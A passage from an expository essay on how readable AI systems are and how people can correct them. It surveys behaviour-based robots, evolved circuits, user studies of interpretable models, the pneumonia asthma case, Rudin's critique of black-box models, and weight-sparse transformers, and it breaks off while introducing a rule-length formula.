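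One of Maes's examples is a program that helps someone use a computer. A knowledge-based version might detect that the user has opened a file called "paper.tex", deduce that they plan to write a document, and infer that they will need to format, preview and print it. A behaviour-based version would have a separate module for each command. The printing module would record the situations in which the user printed something, and offer to print when a similar one came up. To an observer, this version would also seem to understand what producing a document involves. Maes expected it to adapt as the user's habits changed, and expected the knowledge-based version's model to go out of date quickly.

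She accepted some loss of manageability. In behaviour-based AI, she writes, it matters less that a user can inspect the internal structures and identify which are responsible for some aspect of the behaviour. Sometimes no single structure is responsible. For example, Maja Matarić built a robot that needed two modules together to follow walls, one that steered towards the wall when the robot was too far away and another that steered away when it was too close.

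This makes even a simple correction slightly harder, because changing one behaviour requires knowing about both modules. Suppose one module steers the robot towards the wall beyond 60 centimetres, the other steers it away within 40, and the owner wants the robot to stay closer. If someone lowers only the 60 to 35, the two modules will give opposite commands whenever the robot is between 35 and 40 centimetres from the wall.

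Maes also conceded that the approach had produced only "proofs-of-concept" and was far from a systematic method. Researchers had proposed many ways for a system to choose between actions, but had no agreed criteria for comparing them. She thought the approach could not be scaled up without a theory of how a system's overall behaviour emerges from its local rules. Proving that a behaviour-based system will perform well also requires a model of its environment, which makes verification harder than for a program on its own.

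The two traditions' results are difficult to compare because they worked on different problems and, as Maes admits, neither had much success with the other's. She says a behaviour-based robot would patrol offices more reliably than a knowledge-based one, but she relies on Brooks's own arguments and demonstrations to support this.

### What builders found when they added layers

Brooks's best evidence that layers are easy to add is Genghis, a six-legged, one-kilogram robot. His group first made it stand, then walk, then adjust to rough ground, lift its feet over obstacles and follow people. According to Brooks, they added each ability without deleting or changing anything in the existing network.

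Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported a very different experience in 1991. Gat quotes their main complaint, that the subsumption architecture is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so Hartley and Pipitone could not design the layers independently, and the layers became increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, meant redesigning the whole controller. They also found that ranking behaviours was sometimes artificial, since a lower one should sometimes override a higher one. Letting modules communicate through the world, as Herbert's did, rarely helped, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts.

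These reports are compatible because Genghis was built by adding new layers on top of finished ones, while Hartley and Pipitone's complaint is about changing the lower layers. In Allen, for example, the wandering layer uses the push that the bottom layer calculates from the sonar. If an engineer made that push stronger to suit a faster robot, the wandering and exploring layers would also steer differently.

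Ripple-down rules also grow by additions, but the tree limits what each new rule can affect. A new layer on a robot can affect every other module, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore the sensor input the other modules receive next.

*Experiences with the subsumption architecture* describes a simulation for testing subsumption designs and lists redundant code and the complexity of large systems among the problems encountered. Gat considered the robot Herbert the high point of the subsumption architecture, but found no record of it ever completing its whole task without a mistake. By 1998, no other robot built with the architecture had matched Herbert.

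Bryson (2001), in *Intelligence by Design*, explains one of Herbert's faults. When the robot reached for a can, its arm blocked its camera's view of the can, so the searching behaviour took over again and Herbert never picked the can up. The builders solved this with a timer that let the grasping behaviour switch off the others for a while.

Each behaviour made sense by itself, since the robot should search when no can is in view and reach for one that is. Someone who read both modules carefully could have missed the problem, because it also depended on where the arm and the camera were. Watching the robot, as Brooks recommended, would show that it kept abandoning its can, but not why. The timer also departed a little from the slogan, since it made Herbert's behaviour depend on an earlier event as well as on what it could sense.

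Gat's own group had more success with two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers gave lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. The robots looked for small objects and carried them back to a beacon. Both ran many dozens of trials without failing, although Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Their main drawback was that giving them a new task required rewriting the program. Several groups then independently arrived at designs in which a slow planner and a sequencer select which simple behaviours are active.

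These difficulties came from the way the modules interacted with each other and with their surroundings. Learning did not cause them, because people had written the modules by hand, as Jones did for the Roomba. Even a small program can work this way. Brooks's group fitted the complete three-layer program for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, onto a chip with 256 logic gates.

### Giving one module the job of choosing

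Joanna Bryson, who had worked in the same MIT laboratory, thought that behaviour-based robots stopped getting more sophisticated partly because of arbitration, the job of deciding which behaviour controls the robot. She writes that arbitration becomes exponentially more complex to program as the behaviours increase in number and complexity.

She doesn't derive this, but a simple count shows how it could happen. If each of n behaviours may or may not be issuing a command at a given moment, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Twelve behaviours have 4,096, and the 15 that controlled Herbert's arm have 32,768. Most combinations will never occur or will cause no conflict, but the programmer has to find out which ones matter. Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

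The roboticist Luc Steels argued that behaviours should run continuously in parallel, with no arbitration between them. Bryson heard that Steels's laboratory later gave this up because each behaviour had to include a model of all the others to avoid interfering with them.

Her own method, behaviour-oriented design, puts arbitration in a separate module. The other modules contain the skills, each with the sensing and memory it needs. A skill module can detect when it is able to act, but the arbitration module determines whether it does, using an explicit plan that gives the order and priority of actions. A plan for a cleaning robot might have three entries: get free if stuck, recharge if the battery is low, and otherwise clean. The program runs the highest entry whose condition holds, and that entry can have an ordered plan of its own.

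A programmer who adds a skill now has one place to state when the robot should use it. The skill modules do not need to encode each other's priorities, and the arbitration module can leave out how the skills work. Bryson recommends alternating between adding abilities and simplifying the result, for instance by moving some complexity from the plan into a skill module or back.

This is close to what Digital did when it rewrote XCON in RIME. Bryson's robots are still behaviour-based, but their priorities are explicit statements that people can read and change. Such a plan would not have helped Herbert's builders foresee that the arm would block the camera, but it would have given them an obvious place to put the repair.

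Bryson's evidence for her method of choosing actions comes partly from a simulated animal that Toby Tyrrell created to compare such methods. The animal has to eat, mate, keep warm, sleep at home and avoid two kinds of predator, and it makes thousands of decisions a day. Tyrrell found that several hierarchical methods did substantially better than Maes's network, in which no module is in charge of the choice. That network could "dither" between unrelated behaviours without finishing any of them. Bryson's method improved on Tyrrell's best results by a statistically significant margin. These tests measured how well the animal did, but not how easily a programmer could correct it.

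### A circuit that worked on one part of one chip

An evolved controller has no designer who could explain how it works. A program generates a population of random designs, then tests and scores each one. It makes a new generation by copying and combining the better designs, adding some random changes, and repeats this many times. Like training, evolution selects whatever scores well, whether or not a person could understand it.

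In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can take on different logical functions and connections. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a square of 100 cells.

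Telling the two tones apart is hard because a signal crosses a cell of the chip in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle. An engineer would normally add a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson did not provide one. He also tested every design on the real chip instead of in a simulation, so evolution could use anything the chip physically did. After several thousand generations, evolution had produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

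Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Fewer than 40 of the 100 did. A few of these had no connected path through which they could affect the output, but the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. They presumably influenced their neighbours through some physical effect that the chip's logical description leaves out. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only over a limited range of temperatures.

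Anyone could inspect this circuit completely by printing all 1,800 bits and drawing every connection, but the drawing would not explain how it worked or predict what it would do on another chip. This problem goes beyond the difficulty of reading a network's weights. The weights at least describe the network almost completely, because two computers with the same weights will normally give the same answers, apart from small rounding differences.

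The circuit depended on one chip because of how Thompson tested the designs, not because evolution inevitably produces such dependence. When he later tested candidates on several chips under different conditions, including different temperatures, he obtained circuits that tolerated these differences. The 1996 circuit proves that a working system can depend on something outside its description, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, especially since Thompson had deliberately removed the constraints, such as a clock, that engineers use to prevent it.

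### Explaining fourteen units

Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, tried to explain an evolved controller fully. In *The dynamics of active categorical perception in an evolved model agent* (2003), a simulated agent moves left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its network has seven distance sensors, five units in the middle and two that drive the motors.

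The units in this kind of network change continuously over time. The activity y of unit i follows the equation

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit j to unit i, θⱼ is a constant for unit j, Iᵢ is any input from the sensors, and σ is a function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The constant τᵢ sets how slowly unit i responds. A slow unit's activity depends on earlier sensor readings as well as current ones, so the network has a kind of memory without a store of facts.

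Beer began by watching the agent. It first centred itself under the object, then moved from side to side as if scanning it, and then either settled underneath or moved away. He swapped one shape for the other during the fall to find out when the agent decided. The agent became gradually more committed as the object fell, rather than deciding at a single moment.

To explain this, Beer used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. He treated the agent and the falling object as one system, then separated them to study how each affected the other. If the object stays in a fixed position relative to the agent, the network's inputs are constant, and Beer could calculate the states in which the network would stop changing, where every dyᵢ/dt is zero. Each of these states moves the agent left or right at a certain speed. Beer repeated the calculation for many positions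 and charted the speeds the network was tending towards, separately for circles and diamonds.

The charts differ, but they do not explain the behaviour by themselves. In a real trial the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, so the network's state lags behind the state shown on the chart, and this lag produces part of the agent's behaviour. Beer's explanation therefore has to include the agent's movement and the object's position as well as the weights, and no unit in it stands for "circle" or "diamond".

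The analysis takes up 35 journal pages for one agent with a single task. Beer did explain what the agent does and why, so opacity isn't necessarily permanent. Someone who knows the mathematics can use this explanation, but it would be much less useful to a person who only wanted the agent to catch diamonds too. The analysis also doesn't show how the work of explaining an agent would grow with the size of its network. In a published reply, the psychologist Shimon Edelman argued that the approach would not scale up without representations.

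### Tasks that need stored knowledge

Kirsh (1991) had made a similar objection to Brooks's robots years earlier, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. He accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or concepts. But he argues that Brooks's approach reaches a limit when the right action depends on more than the present situation, as when someone takes precautions against a future danger or acts on advice. He also argues that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and make others much easier to compute.

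Brooks replied to such arguments that it was unfair to dismiss a robot for lacking abilities its builders had not yet attempted. Nobody complains that a medical program cannot climb mountains, he argued, and it would be just as unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He admitted that his side claimed it would eventually solve the whole problem, but he asked for the same freedom to work step by step that other researchers had.

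Brooks also argued from evolution, noting that insects appeared 450 million years ago but writing is less than 5,000 years old. This suggested to him that reasoning and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. The argument is weak, since the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Brooks considered the alternative that symbols were the crucial invention and had sped everything up, but he rejected it mainly because robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than his own.

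Some of the disagreement was about words. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later retrospective on Brooks's paper of the same name, quotes his remark that people often criticised him for advocating no representation at all. But one of his group's robots, Toto, built a lasting map. Each time Toto recognised a new landmark as it followed walls and corridors, an unused behaviour module became the "place" for that landmark and formed links with the modules for neighbouring places. When a user chose a destination by pressing buttons on the robot, activation spread from that place through the links and guided Toto there, without any module holding the whole route.

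Matarić, who built Toto, later added modules that anticipated the next landmark and roughly estimated the robot's position, which helped it to recover when lost and to tell similar places apart. Toto alone refutes the claim that a behaviour-based robot cannot store knowledge of places it is not currently sensing. It does much less to answer Kirsh's point about advice, because Toto acquired its map by travelling, and Brooks describes no way for a user to tell it that a corridor was closed.

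## Controlled comparisons of readable and opaque models

Brooks's robots and the rule-based expert systems worked on different problems, so their histories cannot show whether a readable system could have done an opaque system's job. In a controlled comparison, researchers give both kinds of system the same task or train them on the same data. Some of these studies measure whether people perform better with a readable model, and others measure how much accuracy a readable model loses or how much extra computing power it needs.

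### Michie's criteria for a learning program

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging a learning program partly by what people can do with its results. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out his three criteria:

- Weak: the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the program also puts what it has learned into symbols, such as rules.
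- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches its result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

A network that filters spam meets the weak criterion, and ID3 meets the strong one because it outputs a decision tree. To find out whether ID3 also meets the ultra-strong criterion, researchers have to give the tree to people and test them.

According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie thought people can understand only programs that fall within a "human window" set by the brain's limited memory and computing power. He therefore did not expect every symbolic result to be understandable.

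Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test the ultra-strong criterion. They disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry by replacing the people in a family tree with invented substances and calling a pair "exothermic" if it stood for a grandparent and grandchild. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules, derived four rules for "exothermic" from a few examples.

The participants were 43 students who already knew some logic and Prolog. One group of 22 saw the examples and tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was correct. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs before seeing Metagol's rules, and 5.24 on a similar test afterwards.

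Practice could explain some of that improvement, since these students took two tests. But a second group, which saw the rules without first trying to find them, took only one test and averaged 4.33, so the rules themselves helped. However, the experiment compared having the rules with having only the examples, not with having an opaque model. A neural network might have classified every pair correctly, but it would not have given the students anything they could apply themselves.

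### Short rules and understandable rules

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested what makes a rule easy to understand. The 78 participants answered questions about family relations defined in Prolog under uninformative names such as "p". Defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules if the program can use only "mother" and "father", but three if it first defines "parent". The shorter version improved scores only under the hardest conditions, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

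The definition of an ancestor is also short. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some ancestor of Y. Yet only 32 of the 78 students could name this relation correctly, and they scored lower on it than on the other three. The definition is difficult because it refers to itself. For all four relations, students who could name the relation from its definition also answered more questions correctly.

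The format of the rules can matter more than their length. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment that compared an unordered set of rules with an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if all the rules above it have failed. People described the resulting categories three times as accurately from the unordered set. In Audemard's classification, both formats are hard for a computer to explain and check. The amount of computing needed for these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well people will understand the rules.

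### Correct explanations that made people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that learned rules can also do harm. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to students in London, pupils at a German school and people recruited online, but the explanations had no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults knew the game too well and that the pupils had too much to take in.

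They therefore disguised this game too. In the Island Game, players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses. A program called MIPlain learned rules for choosing a winning move:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
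- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two territories in a line whose third is free, and your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent's reply leaves you with no pairs but in a position where the rule for winning in two applies.

Ai and colleagues analysed 58 online participants whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 of whom received explanations. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. The explanations made no difference on positions that a player could win in one move. People who received explanations did better than the others on positions winnable in two moves, but their scores on positions winnable in three fell after the explanations. Both differences were statistically significant. A group of 13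 students gave no clear result.

Nothing was wrong with the rule for winning in three. Ai and colleagues think it was too long, so that people learned only part of it. Written out in full, it has seven clauses. They estimate the number of possible rule sets that a learner would have to search through as

mⁿ p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of clauses, m the number of patterns a clause can follow, p the number of basic concepts, and j the most conditions a clause can have. Here m is 4 and p and j are both 2, so each extra clause multiplies the total by 32. Four clauses give about a million possibilities, and seven give about 34 billion.

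They also propose that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. This would explain why the rule did not help when a player could win in one move, since it saves no work there. They call these two limits together a "cognitive window".

The evidence for the window is fairly weak. Ai and colleagues set the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students, based on how much of the strategy people could describe after playing. The same experiment supplied both the limit and the evidence for it. The harm is still a reason for caution about larger readable models. Ai and colleagues mention that early attempts to learn chess endgames with ID3 produced trees so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding them.

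They suggest teaching a long rule in smaller pieces as one remedy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that programs that do scientific research should aim to meet the ultra-strong criterion, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

### Seeing inside a model and noticing its mistakes

People who use a model's predictions also need to notice when one is badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside the model helps them do this. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with a model's help.

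The model predicted an apartment's price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom, $1,000 for each square foot, and a constant. One version used only those two features, while another used six more, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the numbers in the model, and others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, which the researchers chose so that, with one exception, both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

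In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the numbers in the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction.

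The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which would make sense in a large family home but not in a one-bedroom apartment. Participants who could see the numbers were worse at correcting this mistake, since their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

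The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Correcting the large error when the numbers were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

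Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. This fits the fourth experiment, in which the warning removed the disadvantage. It also fits the first two, in which people who saw all eight numbers did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

The black box in these experiments was the same kind of sum as the readable model with its numbers hidden, so the results measure the effect of seeing inside a model and don't show how people would have done with a neural network. The participants were members of the public who had used one model for only a few minutes. Experts with more time might benefit more from seeing inside a model. The researchers, for example, could see that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed apartments to expose the mistake, which they say would have been harder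 with a real black box.

### The pneumonia model that hospitals did not use

A similar difference between inspecting a model in advance and relying on it case by case decided the outcome of a medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals expose people to other infections. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on.

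The AUC measures a model's accuracy as the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Logistic regression is a readable method that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. On one set of patients, it scored 0.77 and neural networks scored 0.86. Out of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, logistic regression would rank about 23 the wrong way round, and the neural networks about 14.

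The project also tested a program that learned rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that learned this pattern might recommend sending them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

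The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients or without the information about asthma, but they worried that there could be other errors of this kind that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but someone could fix that by changing one weight.

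The project accepted a measurable loss of accuracy to avoid errors whose number and size were unknown. As a result, some patients whom the network would have identified as high-risk could be sent home, though Caruana and colleagues do not estimate how many.

### An accurate model that doctors could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second of the project's two sets of patients with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It calculates a risk score s and converts it into a probability p:

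s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each curve fⱼ gives the effect of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ gives the joint effect of two features, and a user can view it as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no joint effects.

A baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, so an otherwise average patient would have a risk of at least 23%. Anyone can trace a prediction by reading a value off each graph and adding up the values.

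The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and the researchers kept 4,352 of the patients for testing. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs. They also trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving it. Their results were as follows:

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
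| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable additive model was the most accurate for pneumonia and practically tied for readmission. The comparison does not include a new neural network, but the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them at around 0.86, about level with the additive model. The much larger gap of 0.09 came from the project's other set of patients, for which Caruana and colleagues report no additive model. That gap measures how much less accurate logistic regression was than the networks, but a better readable model might have closed it.

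The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. A doctor could remove it by setting that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither edit changes the rest of the model, whereas adding one exception to the threshold unit for the door changed another weight. The data cannot show how far to raise the graph, because almost all the asthma patients received intensive care, so the doctor has to supply that knowledge.

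The correction may also make the model look less accurate. The test patients came from the same records, so those with asthma also died less often, and a model that gives them a higher risk will match their outcomes less well. Caruana (2022) notes in a lecture that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

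The graphs also revealed problems that the old rules had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the original network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule learner had no rules about them. Reading one model can therefore point to possible faults in another trained on the same data, but it cannot identify all of them.

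In another graph, the model seemed unable to distinguish between heart rates from 40 to 120. The researchers checked and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Someone had apparently treated all those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

This kind of inspection gets harder as the model grows. The readmission model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, too many for doctors to examine carefully. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each affects a particular patient's prediction, since often fewer than 100 matter. Doctors can then read individual predictions, but a misleading term that affects predictions for only a few patients could go unnoticed for a long time, as could an error among Cyc's 20 million readable statements.

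Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the graphs as causal. If someone deletes a feature and retrains the model, the graphs for related features will change. Deleting asthma, for instance, might shift part of its effect onto wheezing, another feature. Editing the finished graph avoids this shift.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks results like these are normal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She accepts that neural networks have a large advantage for images, but thinks researchers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

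Her explanation is that many different models often predict about equally well on the same table of data. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The pneumonia results fit this explanation, since five quite different models scored within 0.015 of each other.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program called CORELS learned a model with three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes, and this model predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Because it needs fewer inputs, there are also fewer chances for clerical errors. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake.

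Rudin also argues that comparing models on a fixed set of data misses the main benefit of readability. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. But because the researchers could understand the results, they found errors and false assumptions in the data, corrected them and trained the models again. This improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models they found were simple.

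Courts and hospitals could instead keep the black box and train a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion may be wrong, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that does not.

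The argument from many good models concerns only what is likely, so it can fail. For instance, no small decision tree can determine whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. Such patterns may be rare in real data tables, but only experiments can establish how often they occur.

Having many models to choose from can also be a problem. Dietterich's two trees for pretty and ugly objects fitted the same training data but disagreed on half of all possible objects. Two equally accurate models of reoffending could likewise give the same prisoner different scores, and being readable doesn't make a model's score correct.

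Caruana and colleagues are less optimistic about the usual options. They write that the most accurate methods are usually not intelligible, and that single decision trees and logistic regression are often much less accurate. They don't think this is inevitable, since their own model avoids it, but they point out that avoiding it took a new method. Rudin partly agrees, complaining that universities train researchers in neural networks and not in interpretable methods. She also notes that a company can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to make money from three rules that anyone can copy.

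The apartment experiments also cast doubt on Rudin's claim that if COMPAS were transparent, a judge could see directly that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The price model ignored whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the number of bedrooms, and people who could see its formula were less likely to allow for this than people who couldn't. Judges may do better because they have more training and more at stake, but a court that adopted a readable model would have to test this, and might still need to warn judges about unusual cases.

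### Networks with most of their connections removed

Rudin's argument hardly applies to language models, because they do not work on tables with meaningful columns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself more readable by training small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. They compared these sparse networks with ordinary dense ones that predicted code equally well. Because training produced both kinds, the comparison nearly separates the effect of distributed storage from that of learning.

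Training starts with all the weights in use. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in every part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest networks. Each unit can then connect to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

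To measure the result, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the network has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, by fixing as many of the network's other parts as possible at their average values. The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense ones. The networks relied on these circuits, since removing one and keeping everything else severely damaged performance on its task.

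The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Once the researchers understood this, they could predict when it would fail. In a simplified version, two opening brackets in 20 items of text give an average of 0.1, and one gives 0.05. But two in 200 items give only 0.01, so the circuit can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The network did make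 this mistake. It also wrongly closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment in the code contained an unmatched one.

Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so reading the sparse network revealed a fault in networks that nobody had read, as the asthma rule did in the 1990s. Using a network's insides to predict its behaviour in new situations is one of the five tasks that make up manageability, and this is a clear example of it.

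These circuits are among the easiest cases, however. Gao and colleagues chose three to examine in detail because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some further parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

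A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense one of similar ability, partly because modern chips process numbers in large, regular blocks, which scattered weights don't form. The researchers found it hard to keep sparse networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

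In a network of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The trade-off between capability and readability therefore isn't fixed, but improving it takes still more computing power.

Because dense networks need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to interpret a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each network's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

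*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It examines one of the OpenAI networks, a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks each had an understandable role, unlike in the dense networks, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

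## Laboratory studies that read knowledge from a trained network

Gao and colleagues made small networks readable by training them with very few connections. Almost every network in use has dense connections, so researchers can only extract its knowledge after training. They have tried to do this since around 1990, first by translating networks into rules and later by searching them for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts.

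### Decision trees that imitate a network

*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) divides the early methods into those that build rules from a network's weights and those that build them from its behaviour. Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin in the mid-1990s, uses only the network's behaviour. It grows a decision tree roughly as ID3 does, but the tree learns to reproduce the network's answers, right or wrong.

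Trepan has an advantage over ID3 because it can use the trained network to label new examples. Given only two labelled objects, ID3 had no basis for testing colour instead of size. Trepan could make up a large red square, run the network on it and add the result to its examples, so it doesn't run short of them even deep in the tree, where few of the original ones are left.

Trepan can also test whether at least M of N conditions are true, such as two out of three. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that an M-of-N rule is a threshold unit with equal weights, which makes it a natural way to describe a network.

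The tree's fidelity is the share of test cases in which it agrees with the network. It is hard to make a tree both short and high in fidelity. If the network treats two groups of cases differently, the tree needs a question that separates them, and removing that question to shorten the tree makes it disagree with the network about one of the groups. Even a tree that always agreed with the network might reach its answers differently, just as units with different weights could open the door to the same visitors.

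*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from learned systems. Odense and d'Avila Garcez thought none of the methods available to them had completely solved the problem, mainly because the extracted rules were too complex.

### How long a faithful rule has to be

To measure this, Odense and d'Avila Garcez looked for M-of-N rules that describe single units in networks that recognise images. They scored each rule R as

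L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

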